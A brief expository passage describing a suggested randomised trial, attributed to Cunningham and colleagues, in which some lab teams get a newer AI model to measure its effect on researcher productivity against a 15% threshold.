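Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A laboratory could give some of its teams a new model while the others kept the old one. If the models were one index point apart, the trial would test the 15% threshold directly, though it would need many teams to detect such a small difference.
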